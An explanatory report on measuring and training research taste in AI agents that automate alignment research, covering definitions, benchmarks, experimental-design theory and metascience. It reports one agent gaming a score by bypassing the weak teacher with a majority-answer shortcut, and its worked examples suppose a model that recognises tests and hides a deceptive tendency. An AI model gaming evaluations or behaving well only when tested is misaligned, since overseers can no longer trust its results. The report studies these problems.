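# Measuring and training research taste in AI systems for automated alignment research

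## What research taste is and why it matters for automating alignment research

Research taste is a researcher's judgment about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Scientists have long used the phrase informally. It has recently become a technical term in AI because the companies building the most capable AI systems plan to hand much of their research to those systems, and nobody is sure that the systems' judgment is good enough.

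The work they plan to hand over includes alignment research, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and finding out whether they do. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides it into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical researchers design and run experiments, for instance on which training methods improve a model's score on an alignment test. Conceptual research is theory and judgment about what developers should aim for and how they could measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system better behaved, for example by changing its training data. Cotton-Barratt considers empirical research the most obvious fit for current AI.

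### An example: a weak model teaches a strong one

A good specimen of empirical work is the project in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Such systems are not available to experiment on, so the researchers put a weak language model in the place of the human and a stronger one in the place of the future system. The weak model trains the strong one by demonstrating what it takes to be good answers. At worst the strong model ends up only as good as its teacher. At best it picks up the intended task from flawed demonstrations and does as well as it ever could. The researchers scored the outcome as the "performance gap recovered":

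(strong model's score after weak teaching − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that uses the teacher to bring the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising known methods and recovered 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a workspace, a shared forum and access to a server that returned scores. The copies worked as automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and interpret alignment experiments with little human help. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they had recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents did everything else.

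### The plan to automate in stages

That division of labour is an early stage in a longer process. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the process in three steps, mainly to criticise it. First, developers build agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Second, they use the agents to gather evidence that each new generation is safe, delegating more of the research each time. Third, once agents outperform people at every relevant task, the agents take over primary responsibility for the research. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the new agent joins the work, including the assessment of its own successor.

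Over these steps, judgment calls pass from people to agents. In the early stage, agents raise alignment scores, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment and whether the evidence is sufficient. In the late stage, agents invent new research paradigms and measures, choose directions within those paradigms and increasingly write the safety assessments. The people who remain have a role like that of a funding body that reads reports from its grantees.

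In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith orders the stages of automation by how well people can check the work. Developers would first automate research that experiments or formal methods can test, do a great deal of it, and use the findings to help automate conceptual research safely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and notes that such a system could also be an alignment researcher.

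Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares the progression to a career. New employees carry out tasks that someone else specified. With experience, they receive a goal and find their own method, and the most senior employees decide which problems deserve work. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Practice at other companies looks similar. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR that found no sign of agents setting the research agenda or deciding budgets at any of four leading AI companies.

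### Why taste matters more as execution gets cheap

Execution is getting cheaper. In a second Anthropic project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and flattery of the user. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the project paid human researchers $150 an hour. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 79% of checks on training runs. Anthropic writes that execution "now costs almost nothing in human time", though it still uses computing power.

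Suppose a project takes a researcher nine days of coding and running experiments and one day of making research decisions. If agents take over the nine days, the same researcher can direct ten projects in the time that one used to take. The researcher's whole job is then making decisions, and consistently bad ones waste the computing budget of ten projects instead of one. OpenAI expects the same general shift, in which the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

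Taste may not be what remains scarce. Anthropic suggests, based on its weak-to-strong project, that volume may make up for a lack of taste, since agents that run many cheap experiments could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly. The project by Chen and colleagues lends this some support. They started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced safety researchers, let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and found similar performance. Anthropic adds that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

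In both projects, however, a machine could score every attempt. Brute force works when there is a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the ten-fault project, warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Much of alignment research is like that. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, what matters is whether a deployed system will take harmful actions, and nobody can safely deploy a powerful system to find out. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues consider steering a whole body of research a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.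 Anthropic concedes that with enough volume the bottleneck could move from proposing ideas to making sure the experiments can be trusted. Taste would still be the bottleneck, but at a later stage of the work.

Taste may also be one more ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each answer with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen poorly, the results show a trend among models but not whether any model has better judgment than its users.

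### Competing definitions

Informal definitions of research taste are easy to find. The *Research Taste* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, calls it "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes it as the intuitions and good judgment behind a researcher's open-ended decisions. Four works from 2026 define it more precisely, but their definitions do not agree.

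*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. It defines a paper's impact as the total number of citations the paper is expected to receive over all future years. A model judges well if, given two papers from the same field and period, it usually picks the one with more impact. It proposes well if the ideas it generates from existing papers have high expected impact. The paper defends using a communal standard by citing the philosopher David Hume, who held that the agreement of competent critics can supply a standard where individual preferences cannot. The definition does not cover experiments, and it gives little weight to correct ideas that everyone ignores.

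*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as good judgment in choosing what to read, which problems to work on and which methods to try. This definition extends to later stages of research, but not to anything after results start coming in. Kanke defines taste more narrowly and strictly, as judging which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known, and traces this idea to the mathematician Richard Hamming in 1986. On this view, an experiment is useful only if its outcome is not obvious beforehand and the researcher's expectation about it is accurate enough to act on. Overconfidence therefore counts as bad taste under Kanke's definition, but not under those of Tong or Zhong and their colleagues.

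*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives the broadest of the four definitions, describing research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It is the only one that explicitly includes interpretation. This is a strong reason to prefer it, since a researcher who asks good questions but misreads the results will mislead everyone who relies on the work.

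Three components are enough to cover the other definitions of research taste: problem selection, experiment design, and interpretation. Problem selection is deciding which questions are worth working on. It includes deciding what to read, because that determines which problems a researcher notices. Experiment design is choosing the methods and tests for a given problem. Interpretation is deciding what the results show and when to give up on an approach. Experiment design and interpretation together make up experimental taste. Writing the code and keeping the machines running are not part of research taste.

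### How each component can fail alone

In the weak-to-strong project, people chose the problem, and they knowingly took one with a single objective score. They said that most alignment problems are less neat, and hoped that a general method might later help with those. If agents chose the same problem merely because progress on it is easy to show, they could spend months designing careful experiments, reading them correctly and closing gaps between small models without bringing anyone closer to supervising a system whose work people cannot grade. Nothing in the experiments would reveal that the agents had chosen the problem for a bad reason.

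The project's design did have a weakness. The agents developed their methods on one pair of small models, and such an experiment cannot distinguish a general way of learning from weak teachers from a trick that suits those two models. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The problem was worth solving and 0.97 was a true score. The experiment was too narrow to say whether the method would work elsewhere. (Anthropic also blames its own follow-up, which used a simple scoring method and tried a single idea.)

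Interpreting results takes taste even when the test is well designed. Anthropic tested the agents' two best methods on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not seen. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the runner-up recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. Someone who read only the mathematics results could wrongly conclude that both methods were general. A high score can also come from a shortcut. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and told the strong model to give that answer. Anthropic caught the shortcut and disqualified the entry, whose score could have been mistaken for evidence about weak teachers even though the method did not use one.

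### What a test of taste can observe

Research taste is hard to measure partly because an examiner cannot score an intuition. People also tend to judge a researcher's taste by whether the project worked, although luck and programming skill also affect the outcome. Ideas that a researcher rejects are seldom tested, so nobody learns what they would have shown. A usable definition of taste has to name a choice that someone can record and a fact or verdict to compare it with. Researchers have so far used four standards for this comparison: expert preference, the later literature, experimental outcomes and compute saved.

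In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers rated higher. The usual score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the item with the better label. The best model reached 60%, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Expert opinion is especially useful in alignment because it is available even when no experiment could settle the question, but experts disagree and can share the same errors.

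Tong and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues use the later literature instead of a panel to judge research ideas. Tong and colleagues count citations. Zhong and colleagues compare proposals that models write from papers up to 2025 with what human researchers published in 2026, and find the models far behind. This approach is cheap and covers whole fields, but it assumes that researchers took the right directions, so a good direction that nobody has taken yet counts as a miss.

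Kanke studies forecasts of experimental outcomes. Agents propose experiments, state the probability that each will pass a threshold and rank them. A separate agent then attempts all of them, regardless of rank. A standard measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Kanke's agents forecast better than a base rate, but there is only limited evidence that their rankings improved the choice of which experiments to run.

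Jaffe and Sherburn measure compute saved with a compute multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 20 hours on a graphics processor and the model takes 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model they tested achieved 2.3. To keep programming skill out of the result, they restrict the model under test to proposing experiments and reading the reports, and use the same coding agent to implement the experiments for every participant, human or machine.

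The four measures do not cover the three components equally. Compute saved is the most objective, but it can be calculated only after someone has posed a problem and chosen how to score it, so it cannot measure problem selection. Outcomes show whether a forecast came true, but not whether the question was worth asking. Kanke relies on ratings from other models to judge that. The available evidence on which problems matter consists of opinion and publication records.

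A measure of research taste can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output, and training makes outputs like the high-reward ones more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and compute the reward. Research ideas have no such checker, so developers first train a reward model, whose scores stand in for the verdict of people or of a field, and then use those scores to train another model. Tong and colleagues do this with citations. If the reward model has wrongly learned to favour something, such as a fashionable topic or a confident abstract, the second model learns to produce it.

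## How the theory of experimental design ranks experiments

Every standard in the previous section relies on someone's verdict or on work already done. Statistical theory offers another standard, which a researcher can calculate before running any experiments. The researcher lists the hypotheses, assigns each a probability, and states how likely each possible result would be if each hypothesis were true. The researcher can then rank the available experiments by how much they would learn from each or by how much each would improve a decision. The ranking takes only arithmetic once the inputs are settled, so most of the difficulty lies in the inputs.

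Suppose a language model used to deceive its users on a standard test and, after more training, has stopped. Either the tendency is gone, or the model has learned to recognise tests and behaves well during them. A researcher gives each explanation a 50% chance and can choose among these tests:

- Test A is the old test again. The model passes 95% of the time under either explanation.
- Test B disguises the test as ordinary use and takes one day. A cured model passes 90% of the time. A model that hides its tendency passes 40% of the time, because it sometimes sees through the disguise.
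- Test C has a better disguise and takes four days. A cured model passes 95% of the time and a hiding model 10%.

### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took a measure of uncertainty called entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

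The unit is the bit. Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, and certainty has none. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

expected information gain = entropy now − Σ P(result) × entropy after that result

Test B has a 65% chance of a pass, the average of 90% and 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the model is cured to 0.45 ÷ 0.65, or 69%, which leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty. A failure lowers the probability to 14% and leaves 0.59 bits. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average is 0.79 bits, so the test's expected gain is 0.21 bits from the initial 1 bit of uncertainty. The same calculation gives 0.62 bits for Test C. Test A has a gain of 0 because the probability stays at 50% whatever the result.

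*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review by Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), gives a second way to calculate the same number, which is to start with the uncertainty about the result and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew the truth. For Test B that is 0.93 − 0.72, again 0.21. This version shows that Kanke's criterion, that a good experiment has an outcome nobody can predict, is necessary but not sufficient. If a cured model and a hiding model both pass a test half the time, the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the test is worth 0 bits because all of the unpredictability is noise.

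The biophysicist John Platt had a similar idea, without the mathematics, in his 1964 article "Strong Inference". As *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* summarises it, a scientist should devise alternative hypotheses, devise a crucial experiment that will exclude at least one of them, carry it out, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that survive. Platt also recommended a question to ask about any experiment, which a 2016 blog post quoting him uses as its title, *But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?* Test A disproves neither explanation, while a perfect crucial experiment would show which explanation is right and gain the full bit.

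Information gain extends Platt's rule to experiments that shift the odds between hypotheses without ruling any out, as most tests of AI systems do. It also makes his advice about what to exclude more precise. With eight equally likely hypotheses, an error-free test of one of them gains 0.54 bits, while an error-free test that separates four from the other four gains 1 bit. Platt believed that doing great science is a skill people can learn rather than a gift. The formula supports this for one part of the skill, choosing between experiments, since anyone can learn to calculate information gain. It doesn't cover Platt's first step, devising the hypotheses.

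### Value of information

A bit counts the same whatever it is about. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, objected to this in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. If losing all your assets on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, he wrote, then news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard proposed to value information by what it does for a decision:

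value of information = Σ P(result) × utility of the best action after that result − utility of the best action now

Suppose that deploying the model has a value of +1 if the tendency is gone and −5 if it is not, and that holding the model back has a value of 0. If the probability that the tendency is gone is 50%, deploying has an expected value of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the developer holds the model back. Deploying is the better choice only when that probability exceeds five in six, or about 83%.

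Test B cannot raise the probability enough to justify deploying. A pass gives 69% and a failure gives 14%, and the developer holds back in both cases, so the test is worth nothing even though it provides 0.21 bits of information. A pass on Test C gives 90%, at which point deploying is worth 0.43 on average. Since C has a 52.5% chance of a pass, its value is 0.225. It is worth running if four days of testing would lose the developer less than 0.225 on the same scale. Ranking the tests by information per day would instead favor B, with 0.21 bits to C's 0.16.

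Howard found the most any test could be worth by imagining a clairvoyant who reveals the answer. Here the clairvoyant would say "cured" half the time, and the developer would then deploy and gain 1. No experiment on this question can therefore be worth more than 0.5.

Howard's example shows that the value of learning a quantity can be far out of proportion to how uncertain it is. A company bidding for a contract does not know its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. The second range is only twice as wide, but learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost (27/96 against 1/96), because the company can use it to win the contract at the highest possible price. Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two values.

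Lindley, unlike Howard, wrote about experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes how he later fitted his measure into decision theory, where information is one of many things an experimenter might want to maximise. Information gain is the value of information for one special decision, in which the researcher must publish a probability for each hypothesis and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Information gain is therefore a reasonable measure for early research, when nobody yet knows which decisions will depend on the findings. When a particular decision is at hand, such as whether to deploy, there is no good reason to prefer it to Howard's measure.

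(Economists have a second definition of the value of information, the most that someone should pay for it. It can differ from the gain in expected utility for a person who dislikes risk, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using expected utility to compare information across decision problems when attitudes to risk matter.)

### Repeating an experiment

A single run of Test B is worthless, but a researcher can run it more than once. If the runs' errors are independent, a cured model has an 81% (0.9²) chance of passing twice, and a hiding one has a 16% (0.4²) chance. Two passes therefore raise the probability of a cure to 84%, just above the threshold for deploying.

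| Experiment | Days | Information gain (bits) | Chance of a cure if every run passes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B once | 1 | 0.21 | 69% | 0 |
| B twice | 2 | 0.37 | 84% | 0.005 |
| B three times | 3 | 0.50 | 92% | 0.205 |
| B four times | 4 | 0.59 | 96% | 0.264 |
| C once | 4 | 0.62 | 90% | 0.225 |

Each successive run of B adds fewer bits (0.21, 0.16, 0.12, then 0.10), but the value of the runs for the decision stays near zero for the first two and jumps at the third. A researcher who judged each run separately by its effect on the decision would therefore never do the first one.

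The tests in the last two rows use the same resources, but test C gains more bits while four runs of B are worth more. A hiding model passes C 10% of the time and passes four runs of B less than 3% of the time. Four runs of B also wrongly reject a third of cured models, but this matters little here because holding back a good model only forgoes a gain of 1. The entropy formula doesn't account for the fact that passing a hiding model is five times as bad as rejecting a cured one.

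Statisticians have no universally agreed measure of information because of disagreements like this, as Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*. They do agree on how to rank some pairs of experiments. The statistician David Blackwell showed that one experiment is at least as good as a second for every possible decision if adding random noise to the first's results can reproduce the second's. Test C is better than a single run of B in this sense, because randomly changing 7% of C's passes to failures and 34% of its failures to passes would give exactly B's pass rates. Adding noise can't turn C's results into those of four runs of B, or the reverse, so which is better depends on what the results are used for.

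The figures in the table assume independent errors. Suppose instead that both runs of B use the same template for the disguise, so that half the time the second run repeats the first result. The second run then adds 0.06 bits instead of 0.16. Two passes raise the probability of a cure to 75% instead of 84%, and the developer still holds back, so the pair is worth nothing. If the second run always repeats the first, it adds nothing. Changing the template would help more than adding runs. The same arithmetic applies to safety assessments that combine many related tests.

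### Planning a sequence

In the table, the researcher commits to a number of runs in advance. Deciding after each result whether to do another run is usually better. A developer who will deploy only after four passes can stop at the first failure, which cuts the average time for the four-run plan from 4 days to 2.5 without changing its value.

A sequence can also combine different tests. Suppose the researcher runs B first, and runs C only if the model passes. This plan takes 3.6 days on average, less than running C alone. If the errors of B and C are independent, its value is 0.33, compared with 0.225 for C alone. Passing B alone never justifies deployment, but B quickly screens out most of the hiding models, so the researcher seldom spends four days testing one. Models that pass both tests are also more trustworthy than those tested with C alone.

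In the standard version of adaptive design, the researcher picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, runs it, updates the probabilities and repeats. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) calls information gain the dominant criterion for such designs in many fields, particularly the behavioural sciences. Conveniently, the expected gains of the steps add up to the expected gain of the whole sequence.

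But the standard version is greedy, meaning that it looks only one step ahead. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this is not optimal, because an experiment can affect how much later ones reveal. Suppose a researcher finds a signal inside a model that is related to deception, but doesn't know whether a high reading means that the model tends to deceive or that it doesn't. Reading the signal in this model alone gives 0 bits about that tendency, and so does reading it only in a second model with a planted flaw, which researchers have deliberately trained in so that they can check conclusions about it. Together, the two measurements can give the full bit. A greedy researcher who counts only bits about the first model's tendency would run neither measurement.

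Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Even a single expected information gain can be hard to calculate when an experiment has many possible results, because each simulated result requires its own average over the hypotheses. A recent method called deep adaptive design trains a neural network on simulated experiments beforehand to choose the next experiment from the results so far. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks choose almost instantly and have outperformed greedy strategies in tests. However, someone must still describe how the world might respond in order to build the simulator.

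### Choosing which project to try first

The tests so far all concern one question, but a research group also has to choose among projects. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a simple form of that problem, in which several projects serve the same purpose and the group will use only the best result. The group pays for one project, learns what it is worth, and then either stops or pays for another.

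In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha project costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The omega project costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The company should try omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, safer and worth more on its own. Ignoring delays and interest, alpha alone is worth 62.5 on average and omega alone is worth 28.

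If the company starts with alpha, it will go on to omega whatever it finds, because even with 100 in hand, a 20% chance of another 140 is worth more than the 20 omega costs. So it always pays for both. If it starts with omega, then a fifth of the time it gets 240 and has no reason to spend 15 on alpha. The company ends up with the same best result in either order, but starting with omega saves 3 on average, for an expected 78 instead of 75. Weitzman's own calculation includes development times and 10% interest, which narrow the gap to 56.3 for starting with omega against 55.9 for starting with alpha.

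Weitzman proved that the company can find the best order by giving each project an index, which he called its reservation price. Without interest, the index is the number z for which

cost of the project = average of (reward − z), counting rewards below z as zero

For alpha, z is 70, since half of (100 − 70) is 15. For omega, it is 140, since a fifth of (240 − 140) is 20. The company starts with the project that has the highest index and stops once its best result so far exceeds the index of every project it has not tried. The rule is easy to use because each index depends only on its own project. How far an outcome falls below the index does not affect it. If alpha's worse outcome rose from 55 to 65, alpha would be worth more on average, but its index would still be 70.

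This is an argument for trying projects with a large upside early. It does not favour risk for its own sake, because when every project would yield the same prize, Weitzman's rule is to take the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. The argument also assumes that the company can come back for the safer project, so a doctoral student with time for only one of the two should choose alpha.

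Real research breaks several of Weitzman's assumptions, as he acknowledged. Projects can run in parallel, and researchers can abandon one halfway. Parallel work is especially relevant to automated research, where a developer can start many agents at once and the order matters less. Rewards are often related too, so one project's result changes the prospects of the others. Weitzman thought this generally favored starting with a project whose result reveals a lot about the rest, but he saw no simple rule for it. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, later showed that an index still works for a large class of cases in which the searcher learns along the way. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that a smaller change, letting the searcher adopt an option without investigating it, can alter both the best order and the best time to stop.

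Some evidence suggests that scientists explore in roughly this way. *Exploit or Explore?* studies how structural biology laboratories divide their resources among projects. In its simulations, the laboratories would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations if they had never tried a project in order to learn about it.

A project usually succeeds only if all of its parts do. In that case, Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with the part that is most informative per unit of time, not the easiest one. Suppose a project needs a data set, which takes ten days to build and has a 90% chance of working out, and a training method, which takes two days to try and has a 60% chance. Building the data set first takes 11.8 days on average, because the researcher usually goes on to try the method too. Trying the method first takes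 8 days on average, because 40% of the time the method fails and the researcher drops the project after two days. In general, the researcher should start with the part that has the highest chance of failure per day.

When all options offer the same prize, Weitzman's rule starts with the one that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Steinhardt's rule starts with the part of a project that has the highest probability of failure per day of work. Both rules apply the value of information. They differ because a success makes the remaining work unnecessary when the options are alternatives, while a failure does so when every part has to work. Steinhardt also warns that a failed attempt usually rules out only one way of carrying out an idea, not the idea itself, a caution that also applies to Platt's advice.

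### When the inputs are wrong

Everything above assumes that the researcher listed the right explanations. Suppose there is a third: the model now behaves well in short conversations, disguised or not, but still deceives people during long tasks. Such a model would pass Test C as often as a cured one. If this explanation has a 20% chance and the other two 40% each, a pass on C raises the probability of a cure to 62%, not 90%. The developer should then hold back whatever the result, so C is worth nothing. A researcher who had not thought of the third explanation would have valued C at 0.225 and deployed the model after a pass.

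Decision analysts call the assumption that the list is complete a "small world". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Value of Information* shows how much this assumption leaves out with the example of choosing a career, where finding the options is probably harder than picking one. A researcher can assign some probability to "something else", but the formulas also require the probability that "something else" passes Test C, and nobody can state that without knowing what the "something else" is.

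Even with a complete list, the stated pass rates may be wrong. The 0.225 depends on the assumption that a hiding model passes Test C 10% of the time. If the true figure is above 19%, a developer who deploys after a pass loses on average, and would have done better without the test. Rainforth and colleagues consider design especially vulnerable to such errors because the researcher uses the model twice, to decide which data to collect and to interpret them. In their example, a researcher is sure that a quantity rises in a straight line. Under that assumption, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range. If the relationship is curved, the researcher never measures the middle and so never finds out. In the worst cases, an adaptive procedure keeps repeating nearly the same measurement and collects a poor set of data.

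Statisticians have begun to design experiments that protect against errors in the researcher's model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats design as a game in which an opponent may choose any process within a fixed distance of the model, and the researcher picks the experiment that does best in the worst case. Without a limit on the distance, the opponent could always make the results unrelated to the hypotheses, and every experiment would score zero. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes how the researcher learns from data. In the paper's experiments, this method does about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. Both methods help when the model is slightly wrong, but they do not supply an explanation that nobody has listed, and someone still has to decide how wrong the model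 might be.

The starting probabilities are another weak point, since the researcher may have little basis for them. The 50% in the example is a guess. If it were 40%, Test C would be worth 0.08, and at 70% it would be worth 0.515. Below about 34%, not even a pass would justify deployment. Between 40% and 70%, C's information gain stays between 0.55 and 0.62 bits. In this case, information gain is less sensitive to a made-up prior than the value of information is, which is a practical argument for using it when the prior is weak. The value of information cannot be negative for someone with definite probabilities, because they can always ignore the information, but Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that it can be negative for people without well-specified probabilities, depending on their attitude to ambiguity.

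Rainforth and colleagues answer the general complaint about dependence on a model by saying that it is arguably unavoidable, because anyone who chooses an experiment is reasoning about data that do not yet exist. This is a good reply to someone who wants to replace the theory with intuition, since intuitive choices also rest on assumptions, and nobody can inspect them. Rainforth and colleagues also urge researchers to use richer models, which faster methods of calculation now permit, but they concede that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. Much of alignment research is in that position. For example, researchers have too few confirmed cases of AI models hiding their tendencies to estimate reliably how often such a model would pass a given test.

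Experiments that people run to find new questions are the hardest to rank. A researcher might read a thousand records of a model at work without any hypothesis, notice something odd, and spend the next year studying it. The theory can give such work partial credit because, as Rainforth and colleagues explain, an experiment can inform almost any quantity, including predictions about future data, and not just a hypothesis about the model. Researchers can therefore score an exploratory study by how many bits of information it adds to forecasts of many later experiments. But to calculate that score in advance, they must simulate what the study might find and what would follow from it, which they cannot do for ideas they have not had.

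The theory can therefore grade experimental taste much better than problem selection. When an examiner has written the list of hypotheses and knows the true probabilities, as in some tests of language models as experiment designers, the theory provides a correct answer to compare a choice with, but no way to judge whether those hypotheses were worth investigating.

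## What studies of human scientists show about choosing problems

Scientists have no formula for deciding which questions are worth investigating. Researchers in metascience, the study of how science works, have looked for patterns in millions of these decisions and tested how well experts can predict which projects will succeed. Their findings are directly relevant to AI because most tests of problem selection grade answers against the judgments of human experts or the published literature.

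### What scientists choose to work on

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013 preprint, published in a journal in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans mapped biomedical chemistry from 6.5 million abstracts. They treated each chemical as a point in a network and linked two chemicals once an article had dealt with both. A later article could repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals, or bring in a new chemical. For example, a 2007 article added a link by showing that a peptide protects nerve cells from kainic acid, a poison.

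Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals in published articles repeated known ones, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, even as the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Most of those possible links are surely not worth testing, but Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists still pass up many that are.

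Riskier work earned more citations when it was published. Articles with only repeated links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. These averages leave out failed projects, which produce no article, so Foster and colleagues calculated how often riskier projects must succeed to match repeat projects in expected citations. A scientist who cares only about citations should prefer a new link if its chance of leading to a publication is more than 76% (8.38 ÷ 11.00) of the chance for a repeat project. For a new chemical, the threshold is 65%. If repeat projects succeed 90% of the time, for example, new links must succeed more than 69% of the time. Foster and colleagues guessed that the real chances fall below these thresholds, so that conservative work earns more citations on average, but publication data cannot test this guess. They suggested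 that scientists take the risk in the hope of extraordinary recognition, and winners of 137 scientific prizes did publish more new links and new chemicals than other scientists.

The problems that are best for a scientist's career may not be the best ones for science. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, a 2015 study of millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues modelled science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of facts. They found that scientists mostly explore the neighbourhood of molecules already known to be important. In their model, this slows discovery, especially in mature fields, where taking more risks and repeating less work would uncover the network sooner. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* similarly reports that scientists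 combine facts sooner when the articles behind them are close together in the citation network.

Some of the repetition is useful, though. In a model where the goal is to uncover links, checking them counts for little, even though a second independent test can make a finding reliable enough to act on. Scientists may also favor popular molecules because those molecules matter more to patients.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) measured how unusual the combinations of sources were in 17.9 million papers from every field. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, the study compared how often papers cite the two together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. It classed a paper as conventional if its typical pair was more common than the median paper's, and as novel if its most unusual pairs were rarer than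 chance would predict. A paper was a "hit" if it ranked in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication.

| Typical journal pairs | Most unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Novel | 9.11 |
| Conventional | Not novel | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Novel | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | Not novel | 2.05 |

Papers that combined familiar work with an unusual element were the most likely to become hits, and Uzzi and colleagues found this pattern across fields and decades. But it is a weak guide for choosing a project, because even in this group 91 papers in 100 were not hits.

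### Luck and reputation

These studies can't show how to develop good taste, because their data cover what happened to published papers, not the choices behind them.

Luck alone can produce impressive records. If 1,000 researchers with identical judgment each publish five papers, and each paper has a 5% chance of becoming a hit, about 23 of the researchers will have two or more hits. Anyone who studied those 23 would find shared habits and could easily mistake those habits for the cause of their success.

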